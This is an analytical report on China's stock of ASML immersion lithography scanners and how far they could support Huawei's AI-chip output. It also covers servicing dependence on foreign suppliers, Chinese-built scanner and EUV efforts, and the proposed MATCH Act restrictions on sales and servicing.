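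Sales figures suggest that 350 immersion scanners is a plausible estimate and perhaps a low one. China bought up to 250 from 2022 to 2025. That could leave as few as 100 to cover those delivered earlier, when Chinese fabs were already running 40 nm and 28 nm lines, and any that arrived in 2026. But fabs may not have installed all of their recent purchases, so they may be operating fewer scanners than they own.

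Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* reports a much larger figure from ASML's China manager, Shen Bo, who said that about 1,400 of the company's DUV and measurement machines were installed in the country. That total includes dry scanners and measurement machines, so it is compatible with the figure of 350 immersion scanners.

### What 90 scanners could do

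The American Enterprise Institute estimated that the 90 or so scanners China bought in 2024 could support "several million" wafers a year at 7 nm. It started from a ceiling of 2.4 million exposures per scanner per year, which would require exposing 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year. At that rate, 90 scanners would make 216 million exposures a year, enough for 2.7 million wafers at 80 lithography steps per wafer.

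The ceiling is too high because scanners also stop for maintenance, wait for wafers, run tests and redo exposures that went wrong. Its hourly speed is realistic, since ASML reports that its newest immersion model runs at more than 300 wafers an hour in volume production. An assumed 60% of the ceiling, or 1.44 million exposures a year, is a more sensible starting point than 100%.

The number of exposures per wafer is less certain. About a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion scanner. If the 80 steps count each of those layers only once, and all twelve need four exposures, the total is 116, with 48 for the critical layers and 68 for the rest. That assumes the fab uses immersion scanners for every layer, but in practice it would use dry scanners for many of the coarser ones. If it used immersion only for the critical layers, it would need 48 immersion exposures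 per wafer.

| | Favourable case | American Enterprise Institute's figures | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per scanner per year | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 1.44 million |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 48 | 80 | 116 |
| Wafers per scanner per year | 50,000 | 30,000 | 12,400 |
| Wafers per year from 90 scanners | 4.5 million | 2.7 million | 1.1 million |

The cautious case is less than half the institute's figure but still a very large number of wafers. It assumes that all 90 scanners make 7 nm chips, which they certainly don't. If only nine did, they could still process about 112,000 wafers a year.

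### Working backwards from Huawei's target

Huawei reportedly aims to obtain 1.6 million AI logic dies in 2026. Its Ascend 910C processor contains two dies of about 665 mm² each. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 106 such dies, but its round edge cuts through roughly 26 of them, leaving 80. At a yield of 20%, each wafer would provide 16 working dies, so Huawei would need 100,000 wafers for its target.

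In the cautious case, 100,000 wafers take 11.6 million exposures. Eight scanners can do that in a year.

The 20% figure comes from a low estimate for SMIC's 5 nm process, and nobody outside the two companies knows the yield on Ascend dies. SemiAnalysis has reported rumours of poor "parametric" yields at SMIC, especially on large chips, meaning that some chips work but run too slowly or use too much power to sell as intended. The table shows how much the answer depends on yield and die size. The 13% and 29% yields correspond to a 65% yield on Huawei's phone processors.

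| Die size | Dies per wafer | Yield | Wafers for 1.6 million dies | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 20% | 100,000 | 8 |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 13% | 154,000 | 12 |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 5% | 400,000 | 32 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 143 | 29% | 39,000 | 3 |

Switching to the Ascend 950's smaller die cuts the number of wafers needed by three quarters compared with the 13% row. This helps Huawei far more than a few extra scanners could help SMIC, although a smaller die also has less computing power.

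These are shares of working time, not a factory plan. A real production line needs spare machines and reserves its most accurate scanners for the layers with the tightest overlay. China has fewer of these scanners, but it probably bought about 25 in 2023, three times as many as the whole job requires.

Processors for Huawei's phones come from the same production lines. Making ten million processors the size of the Kirin 9030, at a 65% yield, would take about 34,000 wafers and three more scanners. Even several times as many phones would not change the overall conclusion.

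The American Enterprise Institute uses its estimate to argue that the gap in the controls is enormous. The estimate supports that claim, but it also weakens the case that stopping new sales would soon reduce China's output of AI chips. If China bought more than ten times as many scanners in 2024 as Huawei needs for its 2026 target, Huawei could still meet that target even if China were refused the next 90.

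### Where the scanners are

Most of China's scanners are needed for work other than making advanced chips. We can roughly estimate how the scanners are divided among the different kinds of fab from the number of exposures each kind needs, at 1.44 million per scanner per year.

| Use | Wafers per month | Immersion exposures per wafer | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 50,000 | 116 | 48 |
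| DRAM at CXMT | 350,000 | 20 to 30 | 58 to 88 |
| Everything else | – | – | 214 to 244 |

Only one input in this table comes from a published source. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that CXMT will start about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020. It also reports that CXMT's newer generations of memory depend on multi-patterning with immersion scanners. The 50,000 wafers a month for advanced logic and the number of exposures for DRAM are assumptions.

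The last row covers older logic chips, NAND memory, foreign-owned fabs and any machines that are idle or not yet installed. It is so large that the inputs could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Even if advanced logic took twice as many scanners, about 100, it would still use less than half of the fleet. Tom's Hardware also reported that ASML says most of the DUV machines it supplies to Chinese customers are for "mature and mid-critical" nodes.

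With 48 scanners, Chinese fabs could process 600,000 advanced wafers a year. Huawei would need all of those wafers to meet its target only if the yield on 910C dies fell to about 3%. The wafer limit would rise if a company with a mature fab moved some of its scanners to 7 nm work, as the House committee fears.

### Estimates of AI chip output

Published estimates of how many Ascend processors Huawei makes differ by a factor of four for 2025 alone.

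| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government assessment | No more than 200,000 made in China | – |
| Press report | 250,000 (910C equivalent) | – |
| Forecast based on memory supply | 800,000 (910C) | About 300,000 (910C) |
| Huawei's reported shipments and target | 800,000 | 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 two-die processors |

The first three figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which collected them from other sources, and the last comes from the American Enterprise Institute. The figures for 2025 differ largely because they count different things. The US government counted only chips that Huawei made in China. The institute counted 800,000 shipments, and it says most of them used dies that TSMC made in Taiwan and Huawei imported before American sanctions took effect. A company could therefore ship 800,000 processors while making fewer than 200,000 of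 them at home.

The highest figure for 2026, 1.6 million dies, is a target. Companies often miss targets, and Huawei has good reasons to sound confident about its supply. The forecast of 300,000 finished processors assumes that China cannot make much more high-bandwidth memory. Both figures could be right, because SMIC could make all 1.6 million dies and Huawei could still have to store more than half of them until it had enough memory to finish the processors.

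A third estimate, from the American Enterprise Institute, is that China produces 1 to 2% of the capacity of the "US-led chip ecosystem". If that capacity is measured by the 14 million AI chips that American companies expected to produce and deploy in the United States in 2025, China's share is 140,000 to 280,000 chips. The House committee says Nvidia's Blackwell processors perform two to four times as well as the 910C, so if all 14 million were Blackwells, China's share would equal 280,000 to 1.1 million 910Cs. That range is too wide to favour either of the other estimates, but it makes an output of several million look very unlikely.

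### What limits output instead

High-bandwidth memory is the most likely bottleneck in 2026. US rules restrict its sale to China, and CXMT is only beginning to scale up its own production. In the table's forecast, Huawei's output falls by more than half in a year when its supply of scanners grew. A shortage of scanners would not explain that drop. Making the 600,000 logic dies for 300,000 processors would take about 37,500 wafers, which three scanners could process.

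Memory production also needs immersion scanners, so a scanner shortage could in principle hold back AI chips by limiting the supply of memory. But CXMT already makes ordinary DRAM in huge quantities. It lacks experience in making memory dies with thousands of vertical connections and stacking them without ruining the stack, and an extra scanner would not provide that experience.

The supply of TSMC dies matters mostly because it is running out. If the US government was right about 2025, and each of the 200,000 processors had two dies, SMIC made at most 400,000 Ascend dies that year. To make 1.6 million in 2026, it would have to at least quadruple its output. The scanners for that exist, but SMIC would also need the engineers, the other machines and a stable process at the same time.

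Raising yield from 20% to 40% would halve the number of wafers Huawei needs, freeing etching, deposition and inspection machines as well as scanners. Those other machines are probably scarcer than scanners. China bought nearly 150 immersion scanners in 2023 and 2024, but its capacity for advanced logic has grown only slowly. A shortage of the etching and deposition tools that multi-patterning relies on could explain this, since American companies need a licence to sell them to advanced fabs. A simpler explanation would be that Chinese companies bought most of the scanners to make older chips, as they told ASML.

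Scanners would become a serious constraint if China tried to produce AI chips on an American scale. At a yield of 20%, 14 million processors with two 910C dies each would require 1.75 million wafers and about 140 scanners working on nothing else. To match the computing power of 14 million Blackwells, China would need at least twice as many processors, and therefore about 280 scanners, or most of the fleet.

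## Can China keep its scanners running, or build its own, without foreign suppliers?

After ASML delivers a scanner to a Chinese fab, its engineers maintain the machine there, and the company supplies parts and software. If ASML left, Chinese engineers could probably keep many of its scanners running for more than a year, but no fab has had to try. Chinese companies have built immersion scanners and delivered a few to fabs for testing. A Chinese EUV prototype also exists, but there is no public evidence that it has made a working chip.

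### What a scanner needs

Fabs run scanners day and night, and parts wear out. The laser sends electrical pulses through a gas, and both the gas and the parts around it degrade with use. ChinaTalk's article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which draws on conversations with people in government and the chip industry, describes replacing a worn-out laser as part of an ASML engineer's job. Engineers also have to recalibrate the machine, because a scanner that places patterns to within about 2 nm drifts as its parts heat up, age and get dirty.

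Much of this skill comes from experience. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASML has about 10,000 support engineers working twelve-hour shifts in its customers' fabs. An engineer trains for close to a year, at centres in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine alone. One engineer felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose and caught the problem before the hose burst, which would have stopped the whole machine. The paper is about EUV machines, and immersion scanners are simpler, but a fab that lost ASML's engineers would lose the same kind of knowledge.

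The laser and the projection lens are the hardest parts to replace. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, names the main suppliers of both and the Chinese companies trying to catch up with them.

| What the scanner needs | Main supplier | Possible source in China |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Cymer (owned by ASML); Gigaphoton of Japan | Beijing RSLaser, which has supplied older Chinese machines |
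| Projection lens | Zeiss of Germany | Second-hand lenses; Fujian Zhiqi Photonics is working on new ones |
| Other spare parts | ASML and its suppliers | Unauthorised copies; parts from old machines |
| Software updates | ASML | No established source |
| Calibration and repair | ASML's engineers | The same engineers, if a Chinese company hired them |

### Who may service the machines

Since October 2022, American restrictions on US persons have kept Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing advanced Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron still service their tools there, including tools they could no longer sell to the same customers. In July 2024, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed that the company had employees inside Chinese customers' fabs, TrendForce reported.

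The Netherlands restricts the servicing of ASML's scanners in China through licences, without banning it outright. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would let ASML's service and parts licences for its best immersion scanners in China expire at the end of the year. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, Washington had threatened to stop the servicing on its own if the Dutch and Japanese would not. The Dutch foreign ministry then clarified that ASML needs a licence to provide spare parts and software updates for any machine on the control list, including machines it sold before they were listed. The ministry indicated that it was not planning further restrictions, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*.

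The ministry said the licence requirement covers parts, software and technology "developed specially for this equipment" (Taipei Times, 2024). ASML therefore needs a Dutch licence to send a specially designed part for an NXT:1980i, but not to send one for a dry scanner. The government could end most servicing of the better machines by refusing these licences, without writing a new rule. It does not seem to have done so. In April 2026, more than a year after the supposed cut-off, Bits&Chips reported that the Dutch still allowed servicing and repair in China. Officials may have refused some licences since 2024, but they do not publish those decisions.

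### Would the scanners fail within a year?

ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all of Chinese fabs' advanced tools would be inoperable within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron stopped servicing them. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* made a similar claim in 2024, warning that SMIC's best scanners might stop working by 2025. The scanners kept working, but the Dutch never imposed the servicing ban, so this doesn't refute the claim.

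Nobody appears to have published failure rates that would support the one-year figure. The argument for it is that engineers have to intervene often and that many parts have no other lawful source. This is more convincing for advanced chips than for older ones, because a scanner could become too inaccurate for advanced chips long before it breaks down. If its overlay error drifted from 2 nm to 4 nm, a fab could still use it for 40 nm chips, but it would ruin many of the closely spaced cuts in a 7 nm chip.

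ChinaTalk first points out that China would still have engineers who could fix the machines if foreign toolmakers left. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit field engineers in China instead of sending most of them from abroad, and toolmakers often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. Fabs could hire the same people at higher salaries. However, ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands for some jobs, and local engineers would lose access to the company's software and to colleagues who had seen a rare fault before.

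The second reply concerns parts. Companies that obtain leaked designs already sell unauthorised copies of many chipmaking parts, and RSLaser might be able to replace some lasers. A ban on ASML's servicing also might not stop Cymer and Gigaphoton from delivering lasers themselves. Cymer's American products already need a US licence if they are going to an advanced fab, so Gigaphoton matters more, and its deliveries would depend on Japan. ChinaTalk says nobody knows what would happen. It considers parts a bigger problem for China than labour, which seems right because even an experienced engineer can't improvise a lens element.

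The best real-world evidence comes from 2022, when American vendors withdrew the engineers who supported many of the etching, deposition and inspection tools in Chinese fabs. SMIC still began volume production on its N+2 process the next year, and TD Cowen's estimates suggest that its yields then improved considerably. A fab can evidently keep an advanced line going for years without help from the makers of much of its equipment. But scanners are harder to maintain than etching machines, Chinese and Japanese companies sell substitutes for many American tools, and SMIC had ASML's help with lithography throughout.

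China also owns many more scanners than its advanced fabs need. If half of the working machines failed each year and nobody repaired them, a fleet of 350 would fall to 175 after one year, 88 after two and 44 after three. Advanced logic production probably occupies about 50 scanners, so in principle it could continue for nearly three years if fabs making older chips gave up their machines or stripped them for parts. Chinese engineers would repair at least some of the failures, which would extend that time. But moving a scanner means installing and calibrating it again without ASML, and only some of the fleet has the best overlay, which would shorten it.

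China's scanner fleet as a whole would therefore probably keep running for more than a year without foreign suppliers, though some advanced lines could have problems by then. If the scanners did eventually stop, China would have very little to replace them with. According to ChinaTalk, that could end its advanced chipmaking "for some years".

### Chinese-built immersion scanners

Three companies appear in reports about Chinese immersion scanners, but they may not be building three separate machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is the oldest. Yuliangsheng is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a toolmaker owned by the city of Shenzhen. In January 2026, TrendForce's *China's Lithography Push* cited a report that SMEE had transferred its chip-production scanner business to Yuliangsheng. Six months later, Reuters reported that a third company, Shanghai Aishengna, had absorbed teams from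 both. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so adding their production targets together could count the same machines twice.

The table gives the latest dated evidence for each machine and for the Chinese EUV projects.

| Machine | Latest evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE dry DUV scanner for 90 nm chips | January 2026: reported in mass production | Volume production, by SMEE's account |
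| SMEE immersion scanner for 28 nm chips | 2026: SMEE said it was in final customer validation | Testing in fabs |
| Yuliangsheng immersion scanner | September 2026: SMIC and Huawei testing it; 12 planned by the end of the year | Testing in fabs |
| Aishengna immersion scanner | July 2026: first five reported delivered | Testing in fabs |
| EUV machine in Shenzhen | December 2025: produced EUV light but no working chips | Laboratory prototype |
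| Langdao Silex EUV light source | October 2026: 15 W | Prototype of one component |

SMEE's claims are the hardest to assess. It announced a 28 nm immersion scanner, the SSA800-10W, in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. At a trade fair in 2026, it said its 28 nm immersion machine was in the last stage of customer validation. In April 2026, Bits&Chips relayed a Korean newspaper report in which SMEE described an immersion scanner for 10 nm chips as "already being mass-produced and sold to customers". The report gave no specifications. It is odd for the more advanced machine to be on sale while customers were still testing the 28 nm one, unless SMEE was describing the same scanner used with multi-patterning.

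In November 2026 SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its latest scanners for chip production were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) does not identify them as immersion scanners, so they could be dry ones. China's science ministry recently agreed to pay SMEE about 110 million yuan (roughly €13 million) for one scanner, TrendForce reported. That is less than a fifth of the average price of an ASML immersion scanner, so the ministry was probably buying something simpler.

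SMEE has struggled to sell even old technology. CSET found that SMEE had only 4% of the market for i-line machines, which use 365 nm light and make older chips. For *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviewed Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul. Ahn recalled that China had attracted attention a few years earlier with news of a 193 nm scanner, but had still not heard of a fab using it in mass production.

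The evidence for Yuliangsheng's machine is better because customers are testing it. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report in September 2025 that SMIC had begun trials. The scanner is meant for 28 nm chips, or for 7 nm chips with multi-patterning, and Tom's Hardware noticed that it strongly resembles ASML's 2008 NXT:1950i. A year later, SMIC had bought some of the machines and was still testing them, and Huawei was testing them on its own production lines. According to TrendForce, engineers were trying the machines on less complex chips while continuing to refine them. SMIC still relied on ASML for production.

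Yuliangsheng's scanners also contain foreign parts. Sources told the Financial Times that the scanners use projection lenses from Zeiss, but Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers this contradiction, and industry sources have suggested that the lenses could come from China's second-hand market. If so, Yuliangsheng can't yet build scanners in quantity, because each one needs a lens taken from an old ASML machine, which can't work without it. Huawei is investing in Chinese lens and laser makers to get around this.

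Aishengna is the most secretive of the three and has no website. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with registered capital of seven billion yuan (about $1 billion). In July 2026 a Reuters source named it as the maker of the immersion scanners that The Information had reported on two days earlier. About five were planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, and the expected customers were SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A day after the Reuters story, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five.

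Five machines a year is a trial run, though Reuters called it mass production. ASML sells about 130 a year. The same report, which The Straits Times (2026) carried under the headline *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, adds that the scanner needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's competing models. JP Morgan analysts wrote that what matters in volume manufacturing is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". None of the three companies seems to have published those figures. Gilli and colleagues conclude that a programme sending five machines to several chipmakers is still in development.

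It is harder to say when development will end. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that analysts at the bank UBS expect Chinese immersion scanners in high-volume manufacturing in two to five years, although they put the country's lithography at about the level ASML reached in 2004. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. The July news does little yet to undermine that forecast, because five machines on trial are not commercial-scale production, though *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the news as an embarrassment for it. A successful run of 20 in 2027 would be strong evidence against the forecast. @lithos_graphein, the lithography engineer, thinks even 2030 is too early for China to make machines as good as the ones it can no longer buy.

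China would need far fewer scanners than ASML makes to produce AI chips. On cautious assumptions, about eight ASML scanners could print all the logic dies that Huawei wanted for 2026. If a Chinese scanner had 40% of an ASML scanner's output, the 20 planned for 2027 could print the same number of dies, but only if their overlay is good enough for multi-patterning. A fab could instead use Chinese machines for the less demanding layers and reserve its ASML scanners for the critical ones, although patterns printed on different machines line up less well.

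### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped build it by studying older machines. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* says the team also salvaged parts from old ASML equipment and bought restricted components through intermediaries. The government aimed to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, according to SemiWiki.

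Those dates refer to the first working chips, not to selling machines or making chips at a profit. ASML's EUV programme took 17 years. Generating the light was an achievement, but a scanner must also focus it with nearly perfect mirrors and move the wafer under it with great precision, for months without interruption. Gilli and colleagues argue that getting the components to work together is harder than making any one of them, because heat and vibration from one part disturb the others. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers.

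A fab would need other specialised supplies, which China would have to replace or keep buying. Tokyo Electron makes essentially all the machines that coat and develop EUV resist, and two or three companies, including Hoya and AGC of Japan, make the blank plates for the reticles.

Reports since then have covered plans and components. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. The source produces 15 W, while ASML's production machines have used sources of 250 W or more. It would take about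 17 times as long as a 250 W source to give the resist the same dose of light, so even an otherwise perfect scanner using it would expose very few wafers.

The experts Jo interviewed doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years, and UBS agrees. They also explained why Chinese organisations might publicise prototypes that are far from production. Ahn thought the announcements could be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* also advises caution, noting that rumours of Chinese machines for 5 nm chips had circulated for years and turned out to be false.

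These motives are a good reason to be skeptical of company announcements. They apply less to the Shenzhen machine, because the project was secret and the news came from unnamed insiders. The doubts about that machine are mostly technical. China might also try to avoid ASML's approach. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on generating EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of tin droplets, but the method is still moving out of the laboratory.

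### The suspicion that China has an ASML machine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's executives that the US government believed one of their EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component specially designed for one. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that officials speaking anonymously said they had indications that ASML was acting in bad faith but would not provide them.

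A whole EUV machine would be very hard to hide. It weighs about 180 tonnes, has to be moved by cargo plane, and needs months of specialist work to keep it running. ASML builds few, and argues that it would notice if one moved. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, found that some people in the industry had ridiculed the idea of hiding one.

Silicon Canals reported that American officials later narrowed the claim to transport equipment and components associated with EUV machines. The narrower claim is much more plausible because ASML can monitor a complete scanner remotely but might not know about a part that a supplier or dealer resold. ASML's denial covers only what ASML shipped, so it could be true even if the Shenzhen team had obtained EUV parts from someone else. As of early December 2026, the US government had not published evidence for either version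 of the claim.

### Do foreign sales hold back Chinese toolmakers?

Engineers find and fix a new scanner's faults by running thousands of wafers through it in a working fab. The fab loses output while this happens, so it has little reason to take part if it can buy a reliable ASML machine instead. @lithos_graphein concludes that selling China some immersion scanners keeps Chinese toolmakers out of the market indefinitely. The engineer's best evidence is that Nikon still can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, even though they are said to be as good as ASML's. If Nikon can't win those customers, a Chinese start-up with a worse machine has little chance.

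Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan argues that export restrictions have pushed Chinese fabs to work more closely with local toolmakers, which gives the toolmakers the practical experience they lacked (Techzine, *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*). The timing fits Lin's argument, since Aishengna was founded two months after the Netherlands published its first order on immersion scanners, and SMIC was testing a Chinese machine two years later.

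But continued sales also help China while its toolmakers catch up. SMIC can keep making chips on ASML machines for as long as it takes to test Chinese ones, so a failed prototype disrupts its production very little. CXMT and the NAND maker YMTC have reportedly bought enough ASML scanners to keep expanding for several years. The Chinese government funds local toolmakers whether or not ASML is selling to China. The Shenzhen EUV project belongs to a national effort that began around 2019, before the Dutch government restricted immersion scanners. Further restrictions would give more customers to an effort that is already under way.

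Huawei's role also weakens the argument that ASML's sales deprive local toolmakers of customers. Stanciuc explains that until recently nobody in China had the money and influence to make a fab commit to an unproven scanner. Huawei now does, and SMIC has bought Yuliangsheng's machines while ASML continues to sell in China. If the state can direct chipmakers to test local equipment, it does not have to wait for them to want it. But SMIC might have resisted if it could still buy ASML's best models, so its cooperation may be a result of the controls.

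CSET found that Chinese companies gained market share in other types of equipment over five years, rising from 2% to 7% in deposition and by eight percentage points in dry etching, while lithography remained a critical constraint. Export controls forced American companies out of part of the Chinese market for etching and deposition, which could explain some of the gains. But Chinese toolmakers were already closer to the frontier in both, because the machines are easier to build, and these figures can't show how much each cause contributed.

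@lithos_graphein also makes a more unusual argument about servicing. If ASML had to abandon its roughly 350 scanners in China, as a bill in Congress could require, Aishengna could take over their maintenance and study them part by part. The engineer thinks the data would be even more valuable than the hardware. The scanners constantly record their performance in a form that even the fabs can't see, and ASML uses those records to improve its next models. With the same data, Aishengna could learn how to build the machines that China can't buy.

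If this argument is right, it describes a serious drawback, but the part about hardware is weaker than it looks. Chinese engineers can already take old ASML scanners apart, and have reportedly done so for the EUV project. China has had immersion scanners for well over a decade without successfully copying them. Gilli and colleagues argue that taking a machine apart reveals how individual components work but not how to make them work together, and that most of this knowledge exists only in the experience of many engineers at ASML and its suppliers. The data might fill some of that gap, since it comes from machines in use. To benefit, though, Aishengna would have to get past ASML's software and interpret the records, probably with help from ASML's former Chinese staff.

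CXMT and Hua Hong are both due to receive Aishengna's scanners. If they then buy more for their production lines while they can still get ASML's NXT:1980i, foreign sales are not keeping Chinese toolmakers out of the market. If the machines stay on trial for years, that would fit @lithos_graphein's account, but it could also just mean that the scanners aren't good enough.

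## Should all immersion scanner sales and servicing be stopped?

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to stop almost all sales and servicing of immersion scanners in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to impose the ban themselves, after which the United States would apply its own law to their companies' machines. A softened version appeared in the annual defence bill on 8 December, and as of 9 December Congress had not yet voted on it.

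A ban on new sales would probably do little to reduce China's output of AI chips for several years, because its fabs already own far more scanners than they need to make those chips. A ban on servicing could have a larger effect, but it would also disrupt fabs that make ordinary chips, and it would damage relations with the Dutch more than a sales ban would.

### What the April bill covers

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, and ten co-sponsors introduced the U.S. House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). The bill combines a countrywide control on certain machines with a near-total embargo on certain factories.

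The countrywide control would apply to every immersion scanner, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". It would remove the 2.40 nm limit that leaves the NXT:1965i uncontrolled, and would cover even a second-hand scanner from 2007. It would also cover cobalt deposition machines, etching machines that work at very low temperatures, and the machines that make the vertical connections in stacked memory. Officials would have to follow a "policy of denial" for all these tools, which sounds stricter than the usual presumption of denial. The control would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an.

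The bill could cover much more than immersion scanners. Officials would have to list any chipmaking tool that no "country of concern" (a group that includes China and Russia) makes in high volume and to the standard of the world's market leader. China's SMEE says it makes dry DUV scanners in volume, but few people would call them comparable with ASML's. On a strict reading, officials would therefore have to list dry scanners too, although these have never needed a Dutch licence. The test is also based on what those countries make on the date the bill becomes law, so if a Chinese toolmaker caught up later, ASML would not automatically be free to sell the same kind of machine.

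The embargo on factories applies to every "covered facility", which means any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, apart from existing foreign-owned ones, or any facility with ties to certain companies. Those companies are SMIC, CXMT and YMTC (which the bill identifies by citing an earlier defence law), Huawei, Hua Hong, and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. Allies would have to refuse licences to send these facilities anything that American law covers or could be made to cover. That could include a pump or an old etching tool, because it contains chips. Tokyo Electron could no longer sell SMIC the unlisted machines that Japanese law now lets it ship freely.

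Facilities stay covered if one of these companies has "ever" owned or controlled them, so SMIC could not end a fab's coverage by selling it. The definition also includes facilities under common ownership with a Chinese toolmaker. That would have covered PXW, PST and SwaySure, the Shenzhen fabs that share an owner with SiCarrier. But Chinese cities and state funds own parts of many chip companies, so this test could cover most of the industry, including fabs that make only simple chips. The company test also doesn't require the facility to be in China. A literal reading could cover a German factory because its owner has a research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker, which Congress presumably did not intend.

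### The two servicing bans

The House bill restricts servicing in two ways. Its countrywide controls cover servicing, so ASML could not repair an immersion scanner at any Chinese-owned fab. At covered facilities, the bill bans servicing for any type of tool subject to American law. Servicing includes remote work, software updates, calibration, training and advice on good maintenance practice.

The table shows how the April text applies to four fabs, assuming that officials have not listed dry scanners and that the foreign owner has no agreement with a Chinese toolmaker.

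| Fab in China | New immersion scanner | Repair of an immersion scanner | Repair of a dry scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, making 7 nm chips | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| SMIC, making only 28 nm chips | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Independent Chinese company, making only 28 nm chips | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Existing Samsung fab | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Accounts of the bill differ on whether the House and Senate versions treated servicing differently. The House text plainly bans it. The sponsors of the Senate version, S. 4281, Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts and New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim, described it as banning the "sale or servicing" of equipment, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Both versions therefore seem to have targeted servicing from the start, although the sponsors' description doesn't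 show whether the two clauses were equally strict.

### What happens after 150 days

Under the April text, American officials would begin negotiating with allies as soon as the bill became law. By day 60 they would have to list the covered machines and facilities, and by day 90 brief Congress on the talks and on what they could offer allies to join. By day 150 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted equivalent controls, or name those that had not.

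For any country on that second list, the United States would impose the controls itself. The bill gives officials two ways to do this. They could claim jurisdiction over the whole machine, for example through a foreign direct product rule based on the chips inside it. Or they could forbid the use of American parts that already fall under US law, such as Cymer's lasers, in machines bound for China.

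Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards the controls. If the defence bill keeps these periods and becomes law at the end of 2026, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension.

The Dutch government could probably meet that deadline for scanners. After the American rules of December 2024, it published its own additions and brought them into force within four months. The embargo on factories would be much harder, because Dutch controls mainly list machines and have no general rule for goods going to an advanced fab. The government might need new legislation to refuse named companies everything from pumps to spare parts.

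An allied country that adopted all the controls could make its own licensing decisions again, but with much less freedom than before. After the Dutch took over licensing of the NXT:1980i in 2024, they apparently kept approving many sales. Under the MATCH Act, they would have to refuse those sales too. If they later became more lenient, Washington would have to restore its own controls within 60 days. These requirements conflict with the Dutch preference for deciding case by case, and more time for talks would not change that.

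The 150 days would also give Chinese buyers notice. China bought roughly 75 to 90 immersion scanners a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, it could take delivery of another 30 to 60 before the deadline or its extension ran out, several times the number needed to print all the AI dies Huawei wanted in 2026. The bill requires American officials to take steps against stockpiling, but only if they extend the deadline. The Dutch could do more by holding back licences for the 1980i while they negotiated.

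The whole act would expire after five years.

### Where the bill stands

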